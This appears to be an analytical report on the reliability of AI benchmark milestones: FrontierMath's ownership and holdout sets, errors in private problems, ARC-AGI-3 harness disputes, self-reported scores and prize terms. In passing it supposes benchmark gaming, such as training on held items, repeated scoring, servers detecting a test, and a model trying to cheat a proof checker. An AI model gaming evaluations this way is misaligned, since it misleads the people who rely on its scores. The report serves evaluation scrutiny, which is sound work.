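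The details came out only after a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to that acknowledgement in January 2025. In Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the organization explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had both the problems and their solutions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. (The investor Nat Friedman had paid for an earlier pilot.)

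Epoch's contract required OpenAI's consent before Epoch could disclose the company's involvement, and Epoch received that consent only shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, Epoch didn't say who owned the problems or had access to them. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was the sponsor, but many of them didn't know. The Decoder, citing the LessWrong post, reports that most of the more than 60 contributors had believed only Epoch would use their work. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote in the LessWrong discussion that Epoch had made a mistake in not being more open and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

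Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed with Epoch not to train on the material. One reader replied that Epoch should get this in writing. But a written ban on training would have covered only the most direct misuse. A company that holds the questions and answers can score every new version of its model as often as it likes, without anyone tracking this, and keep the versions that do best. It can also study the problems and commission similar ones. OpenAI staff said that they had done none of this for o3, and no public evidence contradicts them. Outsiders still had to take OpenAI's word for it, which a private set is meant to make unnecessary.

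Epoch's remedy was a holdout, a part of the set that the sponsor can't fully see. The first design, which Epoch was still completing when it published its explanation, had 50 problems. OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. That prevents a model from learning the official answers, but a company could have mathematicians solve the problems. It could also train on the statements alone, as Wang and Heckel did by rewarding a model for agreeing with its own most common answer.

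For Tier 4, a later set of 50 especially hard problems, Epoch withheld more. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, two problems were public, OpenAI had the statements and solutions of another 28, and Epoch withheld both for the remaining 20. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 withheld problems (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI had (11%). If access had helped, one would expect the opposite. But this is at best weak evidence that access didn't help, because the model solved only eight problems and the two groups may not have been equally hard.

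The same test shows how easily a holdout becomes semi-private. Three of the model settings had no API at the time, so Epoch entered the problems into the web apps of OpenAI, Google and xAI. The companies' servers therefore received the statements of all 48 problems, including the 20 held-out ones, but not the solutions.

Epoch AI has since fixed the lack of disclosure. Its 2026 page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, prominently discloses the funding and states that OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. Other companies are therefore still tested on problems that only their competitor can study.

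An organizer can accept money from AI companies without giving them access to its private items. ARC Prize announced five AI laboratories as donors when it started its programme of verified scores. Its policy gives sponsors no access to hidden items and no influence over testing or publication, and staff with a personal interest in a company must stay out of decisions about it. OpenAI, by contrast, bought the FrontierMath problems. For anyone who wants to use a private set for a milestone, knowing who owns the items is more useful than knowing who donated to the organizer.

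### Mistakes that outsiders can't find

Secrecy also hides the items from people who could correct them. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June, Epoch AI released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Tier 4 had 12 corrections and seven removals among its 50 problems.

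Expert mathematicians had written and checked these problems, and AI companies had advertised scores on them for a year and a half. If every error had caused the grader to reject the right answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58% on the original set. The real ceiling was probably higher, since some errors may not have affected the answer. But a 90% milestone on the original set might still have been impossible for any system that didn't reproduce the errors.

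Outsiders could inspect just 12 of the problems. For the problems it owned, OpenAI could object when the grader rejected a model's answer that looked right, but its competitors couldn't. Publishing all the problems would have let specialists at other companies and universities do the same, though corrections might still have been slow because checking a single problem can take a specialist days.

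Outsiders can't tell whether the public ARC-AGI-3 games are easier or harder than the withheld ones. In April 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* described the public games as "materially easier than the private set". In a later testing policy that mentions GPT-6 Astra, the foundation describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones and expects higher scores on the semi-private set. It gives no reason for the reversal.

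The foundation may have intended the public games to be easier and then found from models' results that they weren't. Both statements could also be true if the fully private games are much harder than the semi-private ones, though the paper makes no such distinction. A model scoring higher on the semi-private games than on the public ones would be normal under the later account, but under the earlier one it might suggest that the hidden games had leaked. Readers who can't see the games have to rely on the foundation to say which account is right.

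Independent review helps somewhat. Three professors review ARC Prize's methods and data security, but they don't check every result. An organizer could also commit to publishing each private set once a replacement is in use. Old scores could then be corrected, but developers would have more practice material for the next version.

### Items that don't exist yet

If an organizer writes the test only after developers have submitted their systems, there is nothing to leak beforehand. The K Prize, a programming contest, works this way. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, launched it in December 2024. Entrants submit a system that fixes reported software bugs. After the deadline, the organizers collect new bug reports from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and use those as the test.

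Entries for the first round were due in March 2025. The winner, announced that July, solved 7.5% of the problems and received $50,000. At the time, leading systems were scoring around 75% on SWE-bench Verified, a fixed public test of the same kind of work. Konwinski has offered $1 million for the first open-source model to score above 90%.

Contamination may explain only part of the difference, because the contest also limited computing power and excluded the large closed models that had set the SWE-bench records. The new reports may also have been harder. Someone would have to run one system on both tests under the same conditions to separate these causes.

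This design ensures that the items are new more reliably than a private test set does, because no one has to keep them secret. The organizer can also publish the items right after the test, so outsiders can check them for errors. Entrants can still practice the task, since they know that the test will consist of GitHub reports and can train on millions of old ones. Each round also has different items, so a rise in scores from one round to the next may only mean that the later reports were easier, unless the organizer reruns an earlier entry on the new items.

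Testing after a deadline also requires that the system stay frozen. The K Prize can ensure this because entrants hand over their models. A company that serves a closed model from its own computers could update it after the deadline, and the organizer would have to trust the company's statement that it hadn't, much as ARC Prize trusts companies that say they have deleted data. The risk is small if the test takes place hours after the deadline, but the K Prize's organizers needed months to gather enough new reports.

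In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom discuss the First Proof project as an alternative. It uses results that mathematicians have proved but not yet published, so each problem is certain to have a solution and its difficulty is known. In the project's second round, the organizers ran four AI systems themselves, and 30 referees judged 39 proofs. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. The problems are in effect a private set that can be used only once, and referees have to grade a new set of proofs for every new system.

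### Problems that nobody has solved

A test can also consist of public questions whose answers nobody knows. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes one that Epoch released in September 2026. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. Bloom picked 68 of the 652 problems still listed as open in August 2026. He chose ones he considered difficult and important, and required that a solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

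A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. The checker accepts only a proof of the exact statement Epoch supplied, and it is designed to withstand a model that tries to cheat. The statements and the test software are both public, and this setup avoids most of the problems of a secret set. There is no answer key to steal or to get wrong, and repeated scoring can't reveal one. A statement could still be badly translated into Lean, but anyone who knows the language can look for such errors.

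In the first official run, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Epoch also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets, in which Astra solved three more. One of the three was a conjecture that Erdős dated to 1931, which Astra disproved. Astra had also disproved it during the official run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count that result because it cost $405. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, of which the official run cost about $20,000. A milestone defined only as "AI solves an open Erdős problem" would treat these efforts alike, although they differ greatly in how much search they needed.

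A solution to a problem that specialists have tried hard to solve is strong evidence of mathematical ability, because neither a stored answer nor a simple solver could have produced it. It doesn't prove that the system had an original idea, since Adamczewski and Bloom caution that even a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method, one that everyone had missed. It also isn't evidence of ability across mathematics, because Bloom chose problems he likes, and seven of them concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different).

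We learn much less from a failure. A model may find a correct argument and then run out of money while translating it into Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, about distances between points, the written proof took 18 pages, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to derive a deep result that Lean's library didn't yet contain.

These test items also become less useful once their solutions are public, because later models may train on the proofs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Epoch plans to exclude any problem solved before a model's training data ends and to compare all models on the rest. It had not needed to do this by late October, because no model it had tested had training data from after June,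 according to the companies' published dates.

The filter would keep the comparison fair, but the test would get harder as it shrank. The first problems removed are likely to be the easier ones, so a model that solves 3% of the remaining 51 may well be stronger than one that solved 3% of the original 68. Anyone setting a milestone as a fixed percentage would need to specify which problems count.

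A more serious weakness is that the filter depends on when a solution becomes public. OpenAI had its proofs before it released them. A company in that position could train its next model on the proofs, and the model would appear to Epoch to solve open problems for $300 each when it was recalling unpublished answers. There is no sign that this has happened. Such training would matter for a claim about what a particular model can work out within a fixed budget, because outsiders would again need to know what was in its training data. It wouldn't matter much for a milestone about whether AI can settle important open questions, since some AI system would still have had to find the proofs.

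## Prompts, tools and harnesses supplied for the test

Secret questions stop developers from preparing answers, but people can still help a system while it takes the test. They can put advice in its instructions, let it run code, or choose what it remembers from one step to the next. A ban on training doesn't cover this help, because it comes from the harness and doesn't change the model's weights. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. Which score describes Astra better depends on whether the second harness added ability or only let the model use the ability it already had.

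### How a run works

A language model normally keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the software that calls it, known as the harness, must send everything it needs each time. In an ARC-AGI-3 run, the harness sends a few lines of instructions, a record of the game so far and the current screen as text. The model produces private reasoning and then a reply that ends with an action, such as a key press or a click on one cell.

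The harness extracts the action from the reply. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, it accepts either ordinary text that names an available action or structured data with exactly one action, and it requests another reply if the structured data is invalid. It then submits the action to the game, receives the next screen, adds both to the record and repeats the process.

The instructions at launch were five short sentences. They told the model that it was playing a game and had to win, asked for an action, and ended with "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." A model could therefore leave notes for itself in its replies. The instructions didn't explain the rules of any game or mention that extra moves would lower the score.

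### Why ARC Prize first ruled out harnesses

At launch, ARC Prize said that official scores would use no harness, meaning that models would get no tools and nothing else beyond its minimal prompt and loop. The prompt and loop are a harness in the broad sense, and ARC Prize now calls this interface the Standard harness.

*ARC-AGI-3* gives several reasons for the ruling. Enough human instructions in a harness, or even a well-chosen set of tools, can amount to task-specific engineering, and the foundation didn't want to measure the intelligence of the people who wrote the instructions or chose the tools. Harnesses designed around three games had helped on one unseen game and failed on another. The foundation also wanted every model to face the same conditions. It expected the best general ideas from harness research to be built into commercial models, as chain of thought was, and official scores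 would then reflect them.

In May 2026, ARC Prize still attributed low scores to the models. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that a model could beat a level without learning the game. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of the game ka59 in 37 actions, even though it misinterpreted clicks as teleporting its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept to its misinterpretation and never recovered. In ar25, it discovered on step 227 that it could move a mirror's axis, but then began following rules it had made up.

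### OpenAI's July experiment

OpenAI attributed part of this pattern to the harness. According to the company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026), the official software kept the reply that its model GPT-5.6 Sol gave after every move but deleted the private reasoning behind it. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest messages.

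A screen has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold only about 42 screens. People need around 50 actions for the sixth level of vc33, so a model that needed as many would lose its record of the start of the level before reaching the end.

OpenAI changed both settings by keeping the private reasoning from move to move and replacing deletion with compaction, which summarizes a long conversation so that the model can continue from the summary. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI ran this experiment itself and measured the higher score with both changes in place.

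Forgetting could explain the drift in ar25, if the harness cut Opus's record in the same way. It doesn't explain ka59, where the model remembered a wrong theory that better memory would only have preserved. Even with both settings on, Sol still scored below the average human tester, whose score OpenAI estimates at 48%.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The Opus 5 score came from the semi-private games and the official harness. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) adds that the foundation tested the model at only one level of reasoning effort because time was short. The choice of games alone can make a large difference. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

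Chollet replied that a harness is not allowed if someone made it for the benchmark or built knowledge of the benchmark's format into it. He would allow general API settings that every customer can use and that nobody developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less equal, but accepted this if organizers report the settings and costs. The Decoder took his reply as an admission that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

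### GPT-6 Astra on both harnesses

When OpenAI released Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways on the semi-private games. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's own developer, which for Astra meant preserved reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize published these scores and costs for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies:

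| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

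The adapter raised the score at every level of reasoning effort, by between 36 and 80 points. Reasoning effort made almost no difference with the adapter, as the six scores lie within about three points of each other, whereas those on the Standard harness range from 17.5% to 62.7%. Astra scored higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and the most reasoning available.

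If "none" in the bottom row means that the model does little or no private reasoning, the adapter has little reasoning to preserve, and most of the 61-point gain must come from better handling of the game's history. This doesn't explain why, in the Standard column, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort.

ARC Prize runs each test once instead of averaging several runs. The difference between 98.6% and 99.9% is less than one game out of 55, so the order of the top scores on the adapter may be due to chance. A milestone set at 99% would still depend on that difference. It would also depend on whether the organizer chose one of the six effort levels beforehand or took the best score among them.

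The adapter was also cheaper. On games that both harnesses solved at the same level of effort, it used 49% fewer tokens (the word fragments by which companies bill for text) and ran about 3.7 times faster. Even so, all 12 runs exceeded the $10,000 limit that ARC Prize's testing policy sets for a semi-private run. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, according to its notes, shows only systems that cost less than this. If ARC Prize had strictly enforced the limit, Astra would not have received an official score.

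The foundation decided to report results from both harnesses and label them. It says the Standard harness compares models under one minimal interface, while the adapter measures how well a model plays with the memory features its developer built for it.

### Comparisons across harnesses

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% and credited the whole 92-point difference to the model. The technology site TNW made the same comparison, then corrected it in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra, the newer model, scored 62.7%. The gain with the harness held constant was therefore 55 points, and switching Astra to the adapter added the other 37.

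TNW's correction overcorrects, at least in its headline. OpenAI had given Sol the same two kinds of memory in July, and Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games. Reaching 99.9% required both the harness and a better model. A fair comparison at that level would need Sol's score with the adapter on the semi-private games.

TNW reports that OpenAI's own figure also changed, from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.99% in the published announcement. The draft figure matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort.

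Readers can still make this mistake when a model's result is reported as a single figure. ARC Prize's *Results* has one column for ARC-AGI-3, which by 20 November 2026 showed 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These scores may well be large improvements on Astra's 62.7%, or may be level with its 99.9%, depending on which harness each model used.

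### Whether a general system should need support

The argument for a bare interface can be set out as follows:

1. The milestone should show whether a system can handle problems for which nobody prepared it.
2. People solve these games without a briefing, tools or special software.
3. Software written to help with the games adds its authors' understanding to the score.
4. Official scores should therefore come from a minimal interface that is the same for every model.

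The second premise is true but omits that people remember their reasons for acting. A tester who clicks a red block to see whether it moves still knows a moment later why they clicked it. On the official harness that OpenAI examined, a model kept its reason only if it wrote it in its reply. The third premise covers advice about the games, but a general memory feature doesn't contain anyone's understanding of them. The argument therefore supports banning hand-written strategies much more than it supports deleting a model's reasoning.

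ARC Prize adds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness. That is plausible, since a person relying on written notes could still solve many puzzles, and Astra got well over halfway. But the Standard score is useful mainly when it is high, because a low score could mean either that a model can't learn the game or that it takes poor notes.

OpenAI's objection can be put in the same form:

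1. The test should measure how well a system learns while it plays.
2. Learning requires the system to keep what earlier moves taught it.
3. The harness deleted the model's reasoning after each move, and in long games it deleted the earliest moves too.
4. Low scores therefore measured a defect in the test.

Here the third premise is true but incomplete. Sol could have written its conclusions into its replies, and choosing what to write down is part of learning. The conclusion is also stronger than the experiment supports. Sol still reached only 38.3% with its memory restored, so the deletions accounted for only part of the shortfall. OpenAI says only that "much of" the model's confusion came from the harness.

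OpenAI says it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. Using one interface for every company's models can therefore disadvantage those trained to rely on preserved reasoning relative to those trained without it. For a milestone about learning unfamiliar tasks, the adapter gives the better estimate, provided it supplies only memory. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, though its results partly reflect how well the models work without features that some of them normally have.

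### Three tests for general support

An organizer who wants to allow memory but forbid strategies needs a way to tell them apart. Chollet's reply suggests two tests, and the definition of task-specific engineering provides a third.

**Does the support contain knowledge of the test?** A workable rule is to count only information that is useful for playing and that human testers had to find out for themselves. Counting all knowledge would exclude even the Standard harness, which has to include the names of the actions and the size of the grid.

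One test of whether a prompt, tool or harness is task-specific is whether ordinary products use it unchanged. If a company already sells a feature to customers with other needs, it probably didn't build the feature for the benchmark. Good ideas can fail this test just because they are new. Chain of thought would have failed when researchers first put it in a harness, because no product used it yet. The test can also be hard to apply when a product is only one part of the harness.

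**Does it help on unrelated tasks?** In the most direct test, the organizer runs a model with and without the support, on both the benchmark and unrelated tasks, and compares the gains. This catches a harness that has no explicit advice but whose designers tried 50 versions on the public games and kept the best. It is also the most expensive of the three tests.

Astra's adapter, as described, passes the first test because preserving reasoning and summarizing a conversation require no facts about the games. It passes the second if OpenAI's account of ChatGPT and Codex is accurate, and TNW confirms that any developer can call the features. It probably passes the third, because every long task benefits from remembering earlier steps, though there is little published evidence for this. OpenAI says that dropped reasoning had previously lowered its score on a public benchmark, but doesn't name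 the benchmark or give figures. None of this shows what Astra practised in training, and a model prepared specifically for the test could still use a general harness.

A hand-written strategy might tell the model to try each key once, click on anything that looks like a switch and watch for a bar that counts down the remaining moves. It fails the first test because people had to discover these things by playing. It also fails the second, and it would help little with a tax return. Vaguer advice is harder to classify. Retrodict, a harness by Ryan Brown, requires the model to check each proposed rule against everything it has already seen before it makes another move. That is sound scientific method and could help elsewhere, but it also suits a benchmark that deducts points for moves. Only the third test could show how far the benefit extends.

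Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a harness that lets a model save memories, write reusable skills and revise its own instructions. Its developers used it on two Pokémon games, without hand-made tools or game-specific support, before they tried ARC-AGI-3. This shows that it works on another sort of game, but not that it works on tasks unrelated to games.

### Tools that the model builds

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness from one of its early testing partners, with a sandbox where the model could run code. Astra wrote programs for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat, one for moving patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against the screen.

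These programs would fail all three tests if a developer had supplied them. They contain the rules of one game, no product uses them, and they are useless elsewhere. But Astra worked out the rules and wrote the code during the test, which is the ability the milestone is about. In Chollet's terms, the programs are skill programs and Astra is the system that generated them. The three tests should therefore apply only to what people put into the harness, here the code space and PRO-LONG's way of organizing the game's history. ARC Prize cautions that its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so this setup measures the model and its tools together.

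The exemption also has to end when the attempt ends. Agno, which makes software for building AI agents, reports 100% on the public set for runs in which the agent reused lessons from its own previous runs. It also gave one of Google's models, at the start of a run, knowledge that an OpenAI model had gathered. Models wrote these lessons, but the later runs began with knowledge of the test. An organizer can prevent this by erasing what a system saved about a game before it plays that game again. Carrying lessons from one game to another is easier to defend, because human testers played about nine games in a session and could do the same.

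Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* combines all these kinds of support. The company ran Opus 5 in the same general software kit its customers use, which would seem to satisfy the second test. But the published code adds a task-specific layer, made up of a program that runs the games and saves each board to a file, prompts that specify ARC-AGI-3's action format, and tools modelled on PRO-LONG. The model then wrote 734 scripts of its own across 25 games. To find out how much the task-specific layer matters, Strands would have to run the kit without it.

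### Self-reported scores

Strands contrasts its 99.95% with the 30.16% that ARC Prize measured for Opus 5. The official figure comes from 55 semi-private games, while the public set has 25. The harness may still account for much of the gap, but this comparison can't show how much.

The same caution applies to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where outside teams list systems that use their own harnesses. All its ARC-AGI-3 entries use the public games. By the end of July, the reported scores included 100.0% for Tycho at a cost of $2,986, 99.9% for Retrodict at $654, and 99.0% for a coding agent called baseline1 at $400. ARC Prize requires submissions to be general-purpose and reproducible, but it reviews them only lightly and normally doesn't verify the scores.

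One of the foundation's own entries, the Human Intelligence Harness, scored 95.3%. Its description reads "Maximum human intelligence built into an agent harness". If a harness filled with human knowledge can score that high on the public games, a high score there is almost no evidence of general ability until someone has examined how the system got it. For another entry, the foundation adapted OpenClaw, an existing agent harness, and gave it memory and the ability to run code. That entry scored 5.2% in May, so general tools don't guarantee a high score.

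ARC Prize verifies a few open-source systems, and it accepts a result only if the public and semi-private scores are within 15 points of each other. A harness that only stored solutions to the public games would fail this check. A harness written for this type of game in general might pass, and someone would have to read its code with the three tests in mind to detect that.

### Support behind the interface

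Nobody outside the company can read the code for a commercial model. ARC Prize leaves code execution off by default and says it will declare any tool it turns on. However, *ARC-AGI-3* concedes that a model may use tools behind the company's interface, where ARC Prize can't see them. With the adapter, preserved reasoning also passes between requests in a form ARC Prize can't read.

The grids are distinctive and the launch prompt is public, so a company could set up its servers to detect the test and add advice written for it. There is no evidence that any company has done this, and a rule against harnesses wouldn't reveal it. Chollet's requirement that settings be available to every customer offers some protection, because outsiders can run the same service on public games and on unrelated work and see whether any added support helps with both. They can do this only for a model that is on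 sale, and they have to trust that the company served ARC Prize the same version.

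## Terms in prizes, bets and forecasting questions

The organizer of a test can change the rules from one model to the next, as ARC Prize did when it added a second harness. People who offer a prize, make a bet or write a forecasting question have to fix their conditions in advance, because money or forecasting records depend on them. Forecasters call these conditions resolution criteria, and a person has to rule on whether a result meets them. One way to check how well a clause protects a milestone is to look for a result that satisfies its wording but defeats its purpose.

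### The ARC Prize rules

ARC Prize runs its annual contest on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. For 2025, Chollet and colleagues offered a grand prize of $700,000 for reaching 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Entries had to run without internet access and within a limit on computing power. Teams also had to release their code and methods, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, before learning their final score. Otherwise, a team that did very well could have given up the prize and kept its method secret.

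While the contest ran, teams saw only their scores on the semi-private puzzles. The organizers used the private puzzles once, after the deadline, which is how this report recommended using a second hidden set. The second set mattered because 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries and could have tuned them to the scores they saw.

The licence clause covers what the entrants wrote. Anything they took from others needs only a licence that permits public sharing, so a team can start from a company's freely available model without knowing what the company trained it on. If the company had trained that model on a million grid puzzles, the team could publish everything it wrote and readers still wouldn't know where the skill came from.

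The ban on internet access keeps the private puzzles from leaking and excludes programs that send each puzzle to a commercial model. But it applies only while the entry runs. Before the deadline, a team could use a commercial model to write and solve a million puzzles, then train a small model on the results and submit it.

The computing limit has the same gap, because it leaves out the cost of preparing the entry. ARC Prize valued the hardware it provided at about $50, which is 42 cents for each of the 120 private puzzles, or 21 cents if the same budget also covers the 120 semi-private ones. The grand prize terms mention an efficiency of about $2.50 per puzzle, but the hardware limit is much stricter. ARC Prize's rules for verifying outside submissions explicitly set no limit on the computing or money that goes into pretraining.

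The 2025 terms are inconsistent about the 85% threshold. One passage requires a score of "at least 85%", and another requires a team to surpass 85%. If each of the 120 private puzzles counts equally, a team that solves 102 scores exactly 85% and would win under only the first passage.

### A prize pays for targeting

Prizes pay people to prepare for the test, which a milestone has to discourage. NVARC's winning entry in 2025 used synthetic puzzles and further training during the test, and scored 24.03%, or about 29 puzzles. NVIDIA (2025) describes it as a fine-tuned model with four billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The runner-up, the ARChitects, scored 16.53% with a language model redesigned to process two-dimensional grids. Chollet and colleagues describe the third-placed entry, which scored 12.64%, as "heavily-engineered".

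None of this broke a rule, and the organizers got the open methods they wanted. But if NVARC had reached 85% in the same way, the grand prize would have gone to a system that might only be able to solve grid puzzles. The contest doesn't bar systems designed for the puzzles, and could hardly do so, since nearly every serious entrant builds one.

In their analysis of the 2025 results, the organizers say that closing the remaining accuracy gap is now mainly a matter of engineering, while closing the efficiency gap still requires new scientific ideas (ARC Prize, 2025). Not all engineering is task-specific, but if they are right, somebody could reach 85% without discovering anything about general intelligence. The company Poetiq had already used a harness to raise Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, which increased the cost per puzzle from 81 cents to about $31. Chollet and colleagues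 consider the harnesses of this kind that they have seen to be domain-specific.

A contest can still help someone who is setting a milestone by showing how well narrow systems can do, which organizers usually have to guess when they decide how much a pass would mean. The 2025 contest showed that a system built for ARC-AGI-2 could score at least 24% using about $50 of computing. A score of 24% from a commercial model was therefore weak evidence of general ability unless its developer could show that it had not prepared the model for the puzzles. Narrow systems could probably score higher than that, because the contest excluded anyone who needed more computing. Cognizant has since reported about 22% on ARC-AGI-2 from eight of its small models combined.

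An unclaimed prize is poor evidence that no AI system can do the task. When ARC Prize announced the 2025 results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the best verified score of any commercial model, 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. It outscored NVARC and cost less than the $2.50 per puzzle allowed by the grand prize terms, but it couldn't enter because it runs on its developer's servers. A forecaster who uses a prize as a milestone is predicting when an open system will do the task on limited hardware, which may be years after a closed system has done it.

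### ARC Prize in 2026

ARC Prize has since tried to pay for more than the score. An early version of its 2026 terms, in *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, promised $425,000 to the top scorer if the entry met the open-source rules and the judges were satisfied with an interview and the "solution type". The interview would let the judges find out how a program works. The condition on solution type might let them refuse a program that relied on brute force, but entrants could not tell from that phrase which types would qualify.

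The later terms drop that condition and divide the money differently. ARC Prize now offers $75,000 for the highest score, $275,000 for the best written account of a solution, and a $150,000 bonus for the first entry to reach 85%. Judges score each written account from 0 to 5 on six criteria and average the scores.

When scores are averaged, a paper can win without the quality that matters most for a milestone. The 2025 award for papers used six equally weighted criteria, including universality, meaning how well the approach works beyond the competition. A paper whose method worked only on ARC puzzles could score 0 on universality and 5 on everything else, average 4.17, and beat a paper that scored 4 on all six. A minimum score for universality would prevent this.

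The ARC-AGI-3 contest still pays by score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 to the first eligible agent that scores 100%. By late November, ARC Prize's results page listed a score of 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, which isn't eligible because it is a closed model.

ARC Prize also offered money for the best open entries at two dates during the contest. It awarded $37,500 at the first, on 30 June 2026, and describes the three winning entries without giving their scores. All three kept the rules, but they differ in how much knowledge of the games their designers built in. The first-place entry, the code-writing one by Tufa Labs, puts only a light harness around a general model. The runner-up, Reki, uses a model to choose moves based on pictures of the board. It also has fixed rules for exploratory clicks, which favour small shapes in rare colours that look like buttons. Human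 testers had to work out what was worth clicking, so these rules fail the test that a harness should contain no knowledge of the games. The third entry, forge, has machinery for proposing several moves and choosing between them, but all of it was switched off in its best run.

These results suggest that ARC-AGI-3 gives entrants less reason to write game-specific rules than the old puzzles did, though three entries are too few to be sure. The contest closed to new entries on 2 November, and ARC Prize planned to announce the final results on 4 December.

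ARC Prize has always kept the right to award prizes at its "sole discretion" and to give more or fewer of them in keeping with the spirit of the contest. This allows it to refuse an entry that exploits a loophole. In 2025 it used this discretion to add five runner-up prizes for papers. However, the clause makes the prize harder to use as a milestone, because forecasters have to predict how the judges will decide as well as how the technology will progress.

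### Mathematics and compression

The trading firm XTX Markets launched the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize in 2023. It reserves $5 million for the first openly shared AI model to perform at the level of a gold medallist in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Smaller progress prizes go to the winners of contests on Kaggle. For the first contest, the organizers commissioned new problems so that no model could have seen them, and required whole-number answers so that a computer could mark them.

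A program can easily satisfy that marking rule without doing mathematics in the intended sense. If the problem is to count the arrangements of 50 objects that have some property, the program can count them for three, four and five objects, spot a pattern and extend it to 50. It earns the mark without proving that the pattern continues, although an olympiad mostly tests proof. The French group Numina won the first progress prize in 2024 with 29 of 50 problems correct. It had fine-tuned a small model on hundreds of thousands of competition problems and had the model run code to check its work. As with NVARC, the rules permitted all of this.

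A group of researchers proposed the IMO Grand Challenge in 2019. Under its proposed rules, an AI receives each problem in the proof language Lean and must return a proof that Lean can check within ten minutes. It has the same time as a human contestant, four and a half hours for each set of three problems, with no limit on computing power. The system must be open source, must not use the internet, and must be public before the first day of the olympiad.

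The last of these conditions is the most useful for a milestone because it fixes the system before anyone outside the olympiad has seen the problems, so nobody has to trust a developer's account of its training data. But it doesn't stop developers from preparing a system for olympiad problems in general. A program that had practised on ten million of them in Lean, and could do no other mathematics, could still win. Whoever translates a problem into Lean could also make it easier by choosing a convenient form.

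In 2025 the Grand Challenge's rules had the opposite problem, excluding models that were arguably better evidence of wide ability than a specialized Lean prover that met every rule. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal olympiad scores from models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Neither model qualified, because both were closed and did not use Lean.

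The Hutter Prize takes an approach closer to Chollet's formula. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who created it in 2006, regards compression as a measure of intelligence, because a program that predicts a text well can store it in less space. Entrants compress a fixed extract of Wikipedia, now one gigabyte long, and must be able to restore it exactly. Their score is

S = size of the compressed file + size of the program

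and the smallest total wins. Without the second term, an entrant could put the whole extract inside the program and submit an empty file. With it, everything the designers build in has a price. A word list that takes up two megabytes is worth including only if it shrinks the compressed file by more than that.

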